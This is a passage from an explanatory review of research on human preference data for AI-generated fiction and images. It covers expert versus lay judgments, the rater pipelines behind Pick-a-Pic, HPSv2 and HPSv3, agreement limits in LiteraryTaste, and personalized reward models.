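The figures for prompted models are averages across the three chatbots, which the MFA writers did not rate equally. The writers chose Claude's passages for quality 43% of the time and the other two chatbots' passages 19% of the time.

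Chakrabarty and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, which make the differences look larger. The ratio for the MFA writers' judgments of style after fine-tuning is 8.16, but the writers chose the AI passage about three times as often as the human one. The ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage (about 2.9) by the odds of choosing the human one (about 0.35). These odds are inverses of each other, so the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds.

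Fine-tuning seems to have worked largely by removing the chatbots' habits. The detector Pangram identified 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, the MFA writers tended to reject those that Pangram scored as most machine-like, and clichés accounted for part of this. Lay readers didn't mind such passages. An earlier version of the paper, with fewer lay readers, had found that the two groups' preferences converged after fine-tuning. In the larger sample, lay readers still favoured the AI by a wider margin than the MFA writers did.

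The MFA writers also agreed with one another more than the lay readers did. On quality, the MFA writers' kappa was 0.41 for the prompted passages and 0.67 for the fine-tuned ones, while the lay readers' was 0.08 and 0.12. The lay readers agreed little on which AI passages to prefer, but they shared a general preference for the AI, since they picked its passage 70% of the time and a group guessing at random would not.

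The experiment does not show that AI writes better fiction than these writers. The writers were imitating someone else's voice, with the content already decided, over less than two pages. Each fine-tuned model produced one passage, which the researchers compared with three human ones. The results for fine-tuning therefore depend on 30 machine-written texts, and GPT-4o had corrected the grammar and inconsistencies in those texts before anyone judged them. All the models are now old, and the leading models of late 2026 might do better from a prompt alone.

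Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026 in which more than 86,000 people compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI's. That is close to the lay readers' 57% preference for prompted models, although the quiz-takers were not a random sample of readers.

### Surface-focused and holistic readers

Earlier comparisons of human and AI stories had contradicted one another, and Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno suspected that this was because the readers differed. In *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), they reanalysed five datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. In one dataset, business students preferred a small language model's film synopses to human ones 58% of the time. In another, critics and writers preferred AI stories to stories from *The New Yorker* only 2% of the time.

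The researchers measured 17 features of each story, including sentence length, range of vocabulary, changes of mood and how predictable the text was to a language model. They turned each reader's ratings into pairs of stories, one rated above the other. For each reader, they trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict from the features which story that person had rated higher. They then calculated how much each feature contributed to the predictions, which gave each reader a profile of 17 numbers. A clustering program sorted the 101 profiles into two groups without any information about who the readers were.

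Most of the business students and crowd workers fell into one group, and most of the critics and professional writers into the other. Creative writing students were split between the two. The paper calls the first group surface-focused, because the most useful features for these readers included sentence length and complexity, vocabulary and ease of reading. It calls the second group holistic. The most useful features for them included the spread of topics, changes of mood, rhetorical devices and sentence rhythm. The term "holistic" overstates the difference, since "rhythm" here means how much sentence length varies.

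The two profiles are tentative. Each dataset had its own texts and only one type of reader, so the program may have separated kinds of text as much as kinds of people. The business students read synopses of about 80 words, which leave little room for a change of mood or topic, while the critics and professional writers read texts of roughly 600 to 2,400 words. The competing human texts also varied, from lightly edited synopses on public film websites to fiction in *The New Yorker*.

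The study also has technical problems. Marco and colleagues set the clustering program to produce two groups. They chose that number with standard tests but accept that a finer division of readers may be possible. The profiles show which features help to predict a reader's choices but not whether the reader likes those features, which the researchers had to infer from the preferred texts. The vocabulary feature also looks faulty, because its average scores for the film synopses are negative, which is impossible under the paper's own formula.

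The experiment with imitated authors is better evidence that training in writing changes what readers prefer, because both groups judged the same passages. It shows less about why their preferences differed, beyond the MFA writers' dislike of clichés and other signs of machine writing.

### What the work pays

Salesforce's researchers paid writers $100 to edit a batch of 25 paragraphs, which usually took three hours. That is about $33 an hour, or $4 a paragraph, and a little over $4,200 for all 1,057 paragraphs. They paid $35 an hour for ranking the edited versions. The 18 writers, who included teachers, editors, a screenwriter and several students, fitted the editing around other work over two and a half months. Six of them did not take part in the ranking, some because of full-time jobs and some because they wanted a break.

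In the later study of the reward model, writers earned $100 for ranking ten sets of three texts. The writers who imitated famous authors earned $75 for each passage, $75 for ten judgments of quality and $100 for ten judgments of style, which took more reading. Lay readers in the same study earned about $15 an hour. All the MFA writers had to live in the United States because the university could not easily pay people without American tax numbers.

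These are research rates, and commercial work may pay differently, but they give an idea of what replacing votes with expert judgments would cost. At $7.50 a judgment, having one writer judge each of LitBench's 43,827 training pairs would cost about $329,000, and probably more, because many of the stories are longer than the passages in the experiment. That would be a large expense for a university but a small one for a leading AI company.

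### Experts' taste or the public's

Experts' judgments are more consistent, so a developer needs fewer of them. Training on a thousand edited paragraphs was enough for a reward model to agree with writers on edited prose much more often than o3 did. Fein and colleagues cite older psychological research in which expert readers also agreed closely when ranking stories and poems. The former *New Yorker* cartoon editor was also far better than crowd workers at identifying popular captions, though that comparison used readers' votes as the standard.

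Consistency may come from shared training as well as skill. The writer who objected to "seemed to amplify" explained that many writing teachers had advised against "seem". The advice may be good, but if 18 graduates of similar programmes follow it, their agreement doesn't count as 18 independent opinions. Writers who learned their craft elsewhere, or who write romance or thrillers, might make different edits. Agreement about faults also doesn't make experts' overall choices easy to predict. In CreativePreferences, written criteria predicted curated lists almost as well as training on examples did, but only because neither method worked well.

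Fein and colleagues argue that edits are suited to revising style but not to judging a whole story, and a 200-word paragraph cannot show whether a plot works. The edits also correct the faults of 2024 models. A newer model that no longer writes "unspoken" would learn little from edits that delete the word, and it may have other faults that nobody has marked yet.

Lay readers are much closer than experts to the people who will read the model's work. If most of them enjoy a passage that an MFA graduate finds full of clichés, it is hard to call their preference a mistake. But combining both groups in one dataset would give the experts little influence. In the experiment with imitated authors, three MFA writers and 19 lay readers judged the quality of each prompted passage. Counted together, they preferred the AI passage about 53% of the time, and a model trained on that total would learn almost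 nothing of the experts' objections.

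## Image choices by app users and paid raters

Researchers have built large collections of image preferences mainly by recording which pictures users of image generators chose, or by paying raters and telling them what to look for. Kirstain and colleagues built Pick-a-Pic in 2023 by offering people a free image generator and logging the pictures they picked. The first Human Preference Score (HPS) was also trained on users' own choices, which researchers copied from the chat service Discord, but HPSv2 and HPSv3 relied mainly on paid raters. Developers have since used reward models trained on both kinds of data to steer image generators.

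### A session in Pick-a-Pic

Kirstain and colleagues advertised their app on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. A visitor signs in with a Gmail or Discord account, agrees to share the results and types a prompt, such as "an old man returning a library book, watercolour". The app shows two images, and the visitor clicks the better one, or a tie button if neither is clearly better. A new image then replaces the rejected one, and the process repeats until the visitor changes the prompt. Each click adds an example to the dataset, and the visitor gradually gets an image that has beaten several others.

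The images came from versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, run with different settings. Raising one setting, the guidance scale, makes a generator follow the prompt more closely and tends to make its pictures more vivid. Users usually preferred pictures made at a guidance scale of 9 to those made at 3.

The researchers banned users who generated sexual or offensive images, ran several copies of the app at once or judged implausibly fast. They also blocked prompts that contained forbidden phrases. They limited each user to 1,000 choices at first and raised the limit from time to time. Without a limit, a few enthusiasts can dominate a volunteer dataset. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), an audit of a widely used aesthetic scoring model, found that 50 volunteers had supplied 87.4% of the ratings in one of the collections behind the model.

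The researchers trained the PickScore reward model on 583,747 examples from 4,375 users, an average of 133 each. The users had written 37,523 different prompts, but more than a third of the examples used a prompt that appeared over 50 times, so the researchers gave less weight to examples with more common prompts.

### What "superhuman" meant

PickScore is a fine-tuned version of CLIP, a model that turns a text and an image into two lists of numbers and measures how well they match. The Bradley–Terry formula uses that measure as the image's score. When a user calls a tie, the target is 50% for each image. If PickScore gives one of them an 80% chance of being preferred, the loss is 0.22, and it reaches zero only when the two scores are equal. Training took less than an hour on eight graphics processors.

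Kirstain and colleagues tested PickScore on 500 choices, each for a prompt by a different user. A prediction earned one point if it matched the user's answer and half a point if only one of the two was a tie. PickScore scored 70.5% and human judges scored 68.0%, so the researchers called its performance superhuman. Random guessing scored 56.8%, probably because answering "tie" always earns at least half a point.

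The human judges were the researchers' friends and colleagues, and they had to guess a stranger's choice. The user who typed the library-book prompt may have wanted the man to look like their grandfather, which nobody else could know. Kirstain and colleagues acknowledge that PickScore beat people who did not know what the user had in mind. Its lead was also only 12 or 13 of the 500 choices, which could be due to chance.

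### Fifty labellers and seven checkers

For *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired 50 people to rank images and seven to check their work. Labellers earned 20 yuan an hour, about $2.80 at the time, which was less than a tenth of what Salesforce's researchers paid writers to edit paragraphs. None had special training in art, although the paper calls them experts in one table.

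Each applicant attended an orientation and ranked 300 groups of images. The checkers looked at how often the applicant's favourite was among their own top two. There was no pass mark, and applicants who often disagreed with the checkers could still get the job by explaining their choices well. The researchers hired 61% of applicants and kept checking at least a tenth of the work.

The labellers had written guidelines for weighing beauty against accuracy. They were to choose a clearly more attractive image even if the other fit the prompt better, and to judge by fit to the prompt only when the two were about equally appealing. For a prompt about a cat with two horns, a well-drawn cat with elf ears was to rank above a badly distorted cat.

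The prompts came from captions of everyday photographs and from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts by Stable Diffusion users. About 15% of the DiffusionDB prompts named the fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% mentioned the website ArtStation. Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT remove such style words. For example, a request for a Renaissance oil painting of the goddess Isis, with two artists' names, became a request for a regal picture of Isis. This made the prompts easier to understand and the comparison fairer to generators that had never learned the names. But it also removed the user's taste, so the generator determined the style and the labeller judged it.

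The dataset has 433,760 images and 798,090 preference pairs. The training set has 107,515 groups of four images, each ranked by a single labeller, which gave 645,090 pairs but no record of where labellers would disagree. The test set has 400 larger groups, each ranked by ten people. Any two of them agreed on 78.1% of pairs, a kappa of about 0.56. Agreement ranged from 62% when the images came from two generators of similar quality to 93% when one generator was much worse.

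### Photographs, Midjourney picks and an entrance test

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) expanded the collection to 1.08 million images and 1.17 million pairs. Earlier datasets consisted mostly of images from old generators, so a model trained on them had few excellent images to learn from. The researchers added images from newer generators and 57,759 photographs chosen from about five million on the internet.

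To find good photographs, the researchers used a model that scores how attractive an image is. The standard open model was strongly biased towards oil paintings, so they retrained it on 20,000 newly rated images. They then sorted the photographs into 12 categories, such as food, animals and architecture, and kept the top 10% of each. Each category has roughly the same share as in a large collection of Midjourney users' prompts. A language model described each photograph, and image generators drew new pictures from the descriptions, so raters could compare AI images with a real one. No prompt has more than 50 images, whereas some in earlier datasets had over 100.

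The dataset also includes images from Midjourney, a commercial image generator whose users had picked one of four images for each prompt. The researchers used these existing choices unchanged.

Raters for the other new pairs had to pass an entrance test. Twenty professional artists had labelled 600 pairs, and applicants had to match the artists' answers on at least 16 of 20 pairs. An applicant who agrees with the artists 80% of the time would have about a 63% chance of passing, compared with 12% for one who agrees 65% of the time. The test therefore removes careful raters with unusual taste as well as careless raters.

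Between 9 and 19 raters then judged each pair. Their instructions, printed in the supplement to *HPSv3*, were to weigh fine detail, artistry and other qualities as well as how closely the image matched the text. In the supplement's two examples, raters took an average of six seconds on one and ten on the other, and the fastest answered in under a second.

### What happens to disputed pairs

According to the paper, each decision had to meet a 90% agreement threshold, and only pairs with a "confidence" above 95% went into training. If these figures refer to the share of votes, the filter removes most of the pairs that divide people. The table shows what happens if ten people judge each pair and researchers keep only the pairs on which at least nine agree.

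| People who prefer the first image | Pairs kept out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 914 |
| 80% | 376 |
| 60% | 48 |
| 50% | 21 |

In the third row, four people in ten prefer the second image. About 48 of these pairs pass the filter because their raters happen to lean heavily one way. On average, the first image wins 46 of them and the second wins only two. With one rater per pair, the dataset would have recorded about 600 choices for the first image and 400 for the second. So the filter discards most of the disputed pairs and makes the rest look like a consensus. If 40% of people prefer a rough woodcut of the library-book scene to a glossy painting, the woodcut will almost never appear as the winner.

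The researchers seem to have calculated confidence differently. One sample pair in the released data has a vote of 12 to 7, or 63%, and a confidence of 0.9999907. According to Ma and colleagues' documentation, confidence depends on the raters' measured ability and not on how the votes were split. The documentation does not give the formula, but a common method treats each vote as evidence about which answer is correct. If every rater picks the correct answer 68% of the time, each vote for an answer multiplies the odds that it is correct by 0.68/0.32, or about 2.1. A five-vote lead then gives odds of 43 to 1, or 98% confidence.

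That method keeps more of the disputed pairs, but it treats the seven people in the minority as mistaken. This makes sense if the question is whether a hand has six fingers, but not if it is whether a woodcut is more beautiful than a painting.

Ma and colleagues report that their raters agreed 76.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% in the HPSv2 dataset, and present this as evidence that their labels are more reliable. Some of the difference may come from the images, because Ma and colleagues' dataset ranges from early generators' failed images to excellent photographs, and Wu and colleagues found that raters agree more when two images differ more in quality.

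### A score with a margin of doubt

PickScore and HPSv2 give each image a single score. HPSv3 gives it a bell curve, with a centre μ and a width σ, and averages the Bradley–Terry formula over the scores that the two curves allow:

P(A preferred to B) = average of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))), with r_A drawn from N(μ_A, σ_A) and r_B from N(μ_B, σ_B)

Suppose image A's centre is 2 points above image B's. With no uncertainty, the formula gives A an 88% chance of being preferred. If both curves have a width of 2, the chance drops to about 73%. If the label records a preference for B, the loss is 2.1 in the first case and 1.3 in the second. The model can therefore reduce its loss on surprising labels by widening its curves for images that are hard to judge.

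This raised accuracy slightly on HPSv3's own test pairs, from 76.3% to 76.9%, and more on Pick-a-Pic, from 70.6% to 72.8%, where the choices had not been filtered for agreement. Replacing CLIP with a larger model that reads both text and images helped much more.

Training uses only the winning image, so a vote of 12 to 7 has the same effect as a vote of 19 to 0. The width therefore does not measure how much people disagree. Ma and colleagues' published example code keeps only μ, so a developer who follows it never sees the uncertainty.

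### Users' wishes and employers' instructions

The two methods record different tastes. Pick-a-Pic users chose both the subject of the images and the standard for judging them. Their prompts include "female portrait photo" and a request for a giant squid towering over the Earth. The data show what AI image enthusiasts wanted to see in early 2023, and leave out anyone who had no interest in making such images.

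Paid raters will judge whatever researchers show them, including subjects that few hobbyists ask for. But they have passed an employer's test and follow the employer's instructions, and there may be few of them. If HPSv2's 50 labellers shared the training work equally, each supplied about 12,900 pairs, or 2% of the total. An average Pick-a-Pic user supplied about 0.02%, so one labeller's taste could affect the data far more than one user's.

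Ma and colleagues trained the same kind of model on different collections, which gives some idea of how far these tastes overlap.

| Training data | Accuracy on Pick-a-Pic | Accuracy on HPSv2's test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 70.6% | 80.2% |
| HPSv2's dataset | 64.4% | 82.3% |
| HPSv3's full mixture | 72.8% | 85.4% |

A model trained on app users' choices predicts paid raters' choices almost as well as one trained on the raters' own. However, a model trained on the raters' choices is about six points worse at predicting users' choices than one trained on the users' own. Users may have judged pictures by personal wishes that the paid raters didn't have, but the two datasets also differ in their prompts and image generators.

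HPSv3's full training mixture has 1.52 million image pairs. About a third come from app users, with 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic and 150,000 from Midjourney. A high HPSv3 score therefore reflects both hobbyists' and paid raters' tastes, in proportions the researchers chose.

### Who the raters are

| Dataset | Raters | Age and gender | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 6,394 app users by mid-2023 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
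| HPSv2 | 57 contractors | 50 aged 18–35; 32 women, 25 men | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| HPSv3 | Number not disclosed | 89% aged 18–40; 56% women | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Most of the raters for HPSv2 and HPSv3 were probably in China, though neither paper confirms it. For HPSv2, Wu and colleagues paid labellers in yuan and warned them that machine translation might garble names in the prompts, so the labellers were not reading the English originals. For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues thank Fuxi Youling Crowdsourcing for supplying raters, and a Chinese state programme helped to fund the work.

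*Finding the Subjective Truth* (2024), which describes two million votes collected by the company Rapidata to compare image generators, gives the raters' locations and their self-reported ages and genders. Africans were over-represented compared with the world's population, Asians were slightly under-represented, and many raters were young. A single pooled score hides any difference between countries, so a worldwide sample helps only if researchers keep the groups separate.

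### Datasets that follow each rater

Newer datasets record which person gave each rating. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) introduced PAMELA, a dataset of about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 AI-generated images. Roughly 200 people rated an average of 365 images each on a slider from "bad" to "excellent", and each image received ratings from 15 people. The dataset includes the raters' ages, genders and nationalities.

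Because the raters saw many of the same images, the researchers could find pairs on which two people had opposite preferences. A model that gives each image a single score must get exactly half of these choices right. A model that also used information about the rater got 61.4% right for people in its training data and 55.2% for new people, whose taste it estimated from a small sample of their ratings. The improvement is modest, but it comes from the kind of disagreement that HPSv3's filter is designed to remove.

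Ratings of paintings provide stronger evidence that such disagreement is more than carelessness. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) analysed LAPIS, a dataset in which about 550 people rated 11,723 artworks. Each work's average rating left 62% of the variation in ratings unexplained. When the works were split in half, people's preferences for abstract over figurative art in one half correlated almost perfectly (0.96) with their preferences in the other.

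What a rater liked before predicts their scores much better than their age and nationality do. Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Fidelity*, used LAPIS and two collections of photographs to predict how far each rater's scores would differ from the average. A person's ratings of other images explained 18% to 31% of the differences. For new raters, predictions based on profiles, which included age, gender and education or experience, were less accurate than assuming everyone was the same.

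That test looked only for people who rate everything higher or lower than others do, so it could have missed a group's preference for a particular style. Young people, for example, may prefer more saturated colours. When Maerten and colleagues used their model to adjust pictures for different age groups, the versions for younger people had more saturated colours. If they do prefer them, HPSv3 may have learned the same preference from its mostly young raters. But this evidence comes from a model's predictions, and the researchers did not ask different age groups to compare the pictures.

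A dataset with better records can still have a narrow sample. *XPASS-Vis* (2026), another dataset for studying personal taste, drew almost all its raters from East Asia. *TASTE* (2026) recruited only ten designers, in eight countries. It advised them to spend about two minutes on each set of four designs, far longer than the HPSv3 raters in the published examples spent on a pair. *DesignPref* (2025) had 20 professional designers compare AI-generated screen layouts and found little agreement among them (0.25 on a scale similar to kappa). The researchers asked the designers for their reasons where they disagreed most. Some preferred dark screens to bright ones, or dense layouts to simple ones.

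*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes a way to handle disagreement before anyone rates an image. Two disability organisations in Kenya and one in the United States each discussed how they wanted their members to appear in pictures, and collected 400 photographs as examples. Kenya's blind community, for instance, wanted to see blind students in school and blind people at work. One chosen representative from each then rated AI-generated images from 1 to 5. The researchers used ratings because the representatives found it hard to choose between two images that were wrong in different ways. Models trained on about 300 of these ratings matched the representatives' judgments better than standard image scores did, but the model for a community that supplied fewer ratings was unreliable.

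## LiteraryTaste: sixty readers and how far they agree

LiteraryTaste keeps the choices of its 60 readers separate instead of combining them into one label. Unlike most of the other collections, it can therefore be used to calculate how often even the best single ranking of the texts could match one reader's choices. Chung and colleagues released the dataset in November 2025 to help developers adapt language models to individual readers. Six of the ten researchers work at Midjourney, which supported the study.

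### A hundred choices per reader

The researchers hired readers in English-speaking countries through Upwork, a website for freelance work. Each reader first answered a survey about their reading habits and tastes, so that the passages could not influence their answers. They then compared 100 pairs of passages, choosing the better one or answering "unsure". The task took two to five hours and paid $100, or about $1 a choice, much less than the MFA writers earned for each judgment. Two of the first 15 readers spent less than ten seconds on each pair, so the researchers dropped them and added attention checks for later readers.

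The passages were about 150 words long. Most came from out-of-copyright fiction, previews of modern novels, stories on r/WritingPrompts, poems, and stories that professional writers had revised in a workshop. People wrote both passages in 1,400 of the 2,000 pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 wrote one passage in each of the other 600. Only 400 pairs shared a topic. The researchers matched the rest at random, so a reader might choose between part of a love poem and part of a science fiction story. That choice may depend more on the subject than on the writing.

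Three readers judged each pair, so the sixty readers formed 20 groups, each with its own 100 pairs. Chung and colleagues measured agreement within each group using a version of kappa for more than two raters. Kappa averaged 0.14 across the groups and ranged from −0.02 to 0.38. If nobody answers "unsure", a kappa of 0.14 means all three readers choose the same passage on about 36% of pairs, compared with 25% if they chose at random. The standard deviation across groups was 0.10. Chance alone would produce about 0.06 in groups this small, so some groups probably did agree more than others.

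The readers did share some preferences. When one passage was by a person and the other by a language model, only six of the 60 readers preferred the human passages overall.

### How well one ranking can suit everyone

Suppose 70% of readers prefer opening A of the library-book story and 30% prefer opening B. A shared ranking has to put one of them first. Its best choice is A, which matches 70% of readers. If m is the majority's lead, here 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, then:

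share of readers matched = (1 + m) / 2

Two readers picked at random agree if both prefer A (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) or both prefer B (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), which adds up to 58%. In terms of the lead:

chance that two readers agree = (1 + m²) / 2

For balanced choices, where chance agreement is 50%, putting this into the definition of kappa and averaging over all the pairs gives:

kappa = average of m²

The average of several leads is never larger than the square root of the average of their squares, so the average lead is at most √kappa. The best shared ranking therefore matches an individual reader at most this often:

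highest possible match = (1 + √kappa) / 2

With a kappa of 0.14, √kappa is about 0.37 and the limit is 69%. A ranking can reach that limit only if every pair divides readers about 69 to 31. If readers were unanimous on 14% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, kappa would still be 0.14, but the best ranking would match them only 57% of the time. For readers with this kappa, the best ranking would therefore match between 57% and 69% of their choices.

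The limit applies to any method that gives each passage the same score for every reader. A reward model trained on millions of choices cannot exceed it, because more data can only help the model predict which passage most readers prefer.

Low agreement doesn't prove that readers have different tastes, because a reader's own inconsistency also lowers kappa. If all 60 readers had the same taste but followed it only 69% of the time, kappa would again be 0.14. In that case a personal model would have nothing extra to learn. Chung and colleagues did not measure how often readers would repeat their own choices.

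A study of chatbot conversations suggests that inconsistency can be large. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, had people talk to four chatbots at once, then rate each conversation from 0 to 100 and rank all four. The two answers named the same favourite only 68.8% of the time, although people gave both in the same session. (Choosing at random would give 25%.)

A reader's inconsistency limits how accurate a personal model can be, just as disagreement between readers limits a shared model. If a reader would repeat 80% of their choices, the same derivation gives a kappa of 0.6 between their first and second answers, and an accuracy limit of about 89% for a model of that reader.

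### Personal models and the best of ten

Chung and colleagues trained a separate model for each reader on 90 of that reader's choices and tested it on the other ten. They did this ten times per reader, so every choice was used once as a test. The most accurate method fine-tuned ModernBERT, a language model built for analysing text rather than writing it, as a reward model. It correctly predicted 75.8% of the test choices, and about 70% with only 15 training examples.

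The 75.8% may be inflated by luck. The researchers trained each model for ten epochs, or passes through the training data, tested it on only ten choices after each one, and reported the best result. Guessing ten choices by coin flip, repeating this ten times and keeping the best score would give about 74% on average. If 75.8% were reliable, it would be strong evidence for personal taste, since no shared ranking could match these readers more than 69% of the time.

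Successive epochs of the same model make many of the same predictions, so the inflation should be smaller than it would be with ten independent tries. The published averages are not enough to work out how much smaller. For a model with a true accuracy of 62%, the best of ten independent tries would average about 85%, so a model no better than that could still have reached 75.8% with less inflation. The result for 15 examples has the same problem, and it is lower than the coin-flipping score.

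| Method | Information about the reader | Accuracy | Best of ten results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned ModernBERT | 90 choices | 75.8% | Yes |
| Small neural network | 90 choices | 71% | Yes |
| Logistic regression | 90 choices | 62% | No |
| o4-mini, prompted | A profile based on 90 choices | 61% | No |
| o4-mini, prompted | Survey answers only | 61% | No |
| o4-mini, prompted | Five choices | 56% | No |
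| One logistic regression for all readers | Survey answers | 55% | No |

The logistic regressions give cleaner evidence because the researchers did not choose among several versions of the result. This method turns each passage in a pair into a list of numbers, subtracts one list from the other and learns a weight for each difference. Trained on one reader's choices, it predicted 62% of that reader's other choices, compared with 55% when it was trained on everyone's choices together.

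The second model also received the survey answers but could hardly use them, because in a logistic regression they shift every prediction for a given reader towards the left-hand or the right-hand passage by the same amount. They cannot make the model predict that a fan of thrillers will favour suspense. The comparison is therefore close to one between a personal and a pooled model, and the personal model did better with a small fraction of the training data. This supports the idea that the readers had different tastes that a model can learn. However, 62% is below the limit for a shared ranking, so a better pooled model might have done as well.

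Chung and colleagues also trained models on the majority choice for each pair. The best model matched 67.7% of the majority labels, and they concluded that pooled taste is harder to model than personal taste. That comparison isn't fair, because each test on majority labels used about 200 pairs. Even taking the best of ten independent tries would raise a score on a test that size by only about five points on average, but it would add more than 20 points on a test of ten choices. OpenAI's o4-mini did about as well on the majority labels without seeing any examples.

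The two accuracy figures also measure different things, agreement with the majority of three readers and agreement with a single reader. The majority often outvoted one of the three, so a model that matches the majority 67.7% of the time would match an individual reader only about 60% of the time, close to the 62% for the personal logistic regressions. It would do somewhat better if it made fewer mistakes where all three agreed. LiteraryTaste gives good reason to think that readers differ, but only weak evidence that 90 choices are enough to model one reader better than a good shared model can.

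### How tastes differed

To describe the differences, the researchers had a language model rate how strongly each passage showed 13 qualities, such as suspense, vivid sensory detail and use of dialogue. They then fitted a model to each reader's choices to find which qualities that reader favoured, and grouped readers with similar preferences.

Most readers had fairly mild preferences. The largest of the ten groups had 21 readers, and one reader, who strongly preferred dialogue, was in a group alone. On average, readers liked suspense, questions of identity and vivid images, and disliked repetition and sentence fragments.

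As a check, other people saw a pair of passages and a chart of the qualities that distinguished the one a reader had chosen, and they identified the chosen passage 90% of the time. Because the researchers had made each chart from the same pair, this result shows that the ratings describe the passages well, but not that a reader's overall profile predicts their next choice.

### What people say they like

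The survey asked how much people read, why they read, which genres they enjoy, and how important qualities such as "original style" or "surprising plot" are to them. Some answers were consistent with the passages people chose. For example, all nine readers in one group said they enjoyed crime, mysteries or thrillers, and that group also tended to choose suspenseful passages.

The survey answers helped o4-mini somewhat, as the table shows, but adding examples of a reader's choices made its predictions slightly worse. The survey was most useful in a model that started with the same weights for everybody and adjusted them slightly using each reader's answers. This model correctly predicted 63% of the choices of readers who were not in its training data. Chung and colleagues do not report its accuracy without the adjustments, so most of its success may come from the shared weights.

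Chatbot users' stated preferences have been even less useful for predicting choices. Chen and colleagues used a dataset called PRISM to predict which of two answers a person would rate higher. A pooled model was right 65.8% of the time. They tried four ways of adding the person's stated priorities, and none detectably improved the predictions. Adding demographic information and experience with AI made the predictions slightly worse.

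Specific requests were more informative than general priorities. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave less credit for length, even when Chen and colleagues counted only earlier conversations. A reader's complaint that a story takes too long to start may be more useful than a high score for "gripping plot", but nobody in these studies tested this with fiction.

People changing their minds doesn't seem to explain the weak link between what they say they prefer and what they choose. Kirk and colleagues invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years and showed them what they had originally written about how an AI should behave. Of these, 92% agreed that it still described their preferences. Yet GPT-4o, given a participant's profile and the transcripts of four conversations, picked the participant's favourite only 40% of the time.

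### Larger tests of personal models

*Rushes* (Xu, Leandro and colleagues, 2026) collected 44,226 choices from 8,167 players of six interactive stories. GPT-4o had written the stories in advance, with pictures, video and narration. At each turning point, the player usually had four options for what should happen next. The players belonged to a programme for testing new Xbox features and took part for fun, without pay.

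Xu and colleagues used the first 80% of each player's choices for training and tried to predict the rest.

| Method | Choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 37.7% |
| Always the most popular option | 36.4% |
| GPT-5 with the player's earlier choices | 34.2% |
| GPT-5 without them | 30.9% |
| Random guess | 25.4% |

Matrix factorization, a technique from recommendation systems, gives every player and every option a short list of numbers and predicts a choice from how well the two lists match. It was 1.3 percentage points more accurate than always predicting the most popular option, or about 111 more correct predictions across the 8,293 test choices. Xu and colleagues see this as a sign of personal taste, and GPT-5's lower score as a sign that language models default to what most people like. But GPT-5 was not given the other players' votes, so it had to guess which option was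 popular.

Matrix factorization's advantage also appeared only among people who had played a single story, where it scored 38.4% and popularity scored 35.2%. Among those who had played two or more, popularity scored slightly higher. If the method had learned a general taste in stories, it should have predicted better for people who had played more of them. It may instead have learned how people play a particular story, for example that those who attack the guard in one scene also break down the door in the next.

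When a player's only earlier choices came from other stories, accuracy fell to 29.1%. Xu and colleagues suggest that someone who likes action in science fiction may not want it in a mystery. However, the choices being predicted were mostly a player's first in a new story, which are hard to predict anyway. Guessing the most popular option was right only about 30% of the time at the start of a story, compared with 42% four choices later.

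*Rushes* has far more people than LiteraryTaste but only about five choices from each. Its players also chose events rather than prose, and a player may pick a risky option out of curiosity without thinking it makes a better story.

Kirk and colleagues tested personalised training by asking people which answers they preferred. They used PRISM ratings to train two versions of Llama 3.1 with DPO. One learned from everyone's ratings together. The other also learned ten artificial tokens for each person, which were added before that person's prompt so that everyone could share one model and still receive different answers. When the participants returned, they compared both versions, without knowing which was which, with the original Llama and with a Llama whose instructions included a written description of the participant.

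People chose the personally trained model's first answer 31.8% of the time, the pooled model's 28.5%, the original's 22.0% and the instructed model's 17.7%. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model for several options, a person would prefer the personal version to the pooled one about 53% of the time. After a full conversation, people ranked the two models first at rates that did not differ detectably. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on pooled preferences, and training on each person's own preferences added little.

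The conversations were about values, controversies and emotional wellbeing, so people may differ more over fiction. The personal model had also learned from ratings of short answers made two years earlier. Still, the small difference is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that the best source of personal information raised accuracy by 0.13 points, while switching to a stronger pooled model raised it by 1.11.

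### Midjourney's personal styles

Midjourney has offered personalized pictures since 2024. A prompt leaves much of a picture undecided, and Midjourney fills in the rest. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images*, the company said these default choices generally reflect the combined preferences and biases of its community. Personalization replaces some of these defaults with choices that reflect the user's own preferences.

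At first, users built a profile by repeatedly choosing between two images, then applied it by adding a short command to a prompt. Midjourney's *Personalization* explains that a setting from 0 to 1,000 controls how strongly the profile affects the image, and that users can share a code that lets others generate images in their style. Midjourney later let people click on their favourites in a long list of images, partly because choosing between two images could make them anxious, as Midjourney's *Personalization and Web Updates* acknowledges.

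According to Midjourney's *Profiles and Moodboards*, a profile needs 40 ratings to start and should be fairly stable by 200, though 2,000 will still improve it. The company does not publish a test to support these figures, such as a measure of how often people prefer their personalized pictures to the default ones.

Midjourney's *Complete Tasks* describes one task that builds a user's profile and another in which users compare pairs of images to help tune a new version for everyone. The 2,000 people who rate the most images in a day earn an extra hour of fast image generation. Before releasing version 8, the company ran another round of ratings to adjust personalization to the new model. Midjourney's *V8 Rating Party* told users that the images would have strongly different styles and asked them to choose by their own taste. A choice between two very different styles may reveal more about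 a person's taste than a choice between two similar pictures of unequal quality, since most people would choose the better-made one.

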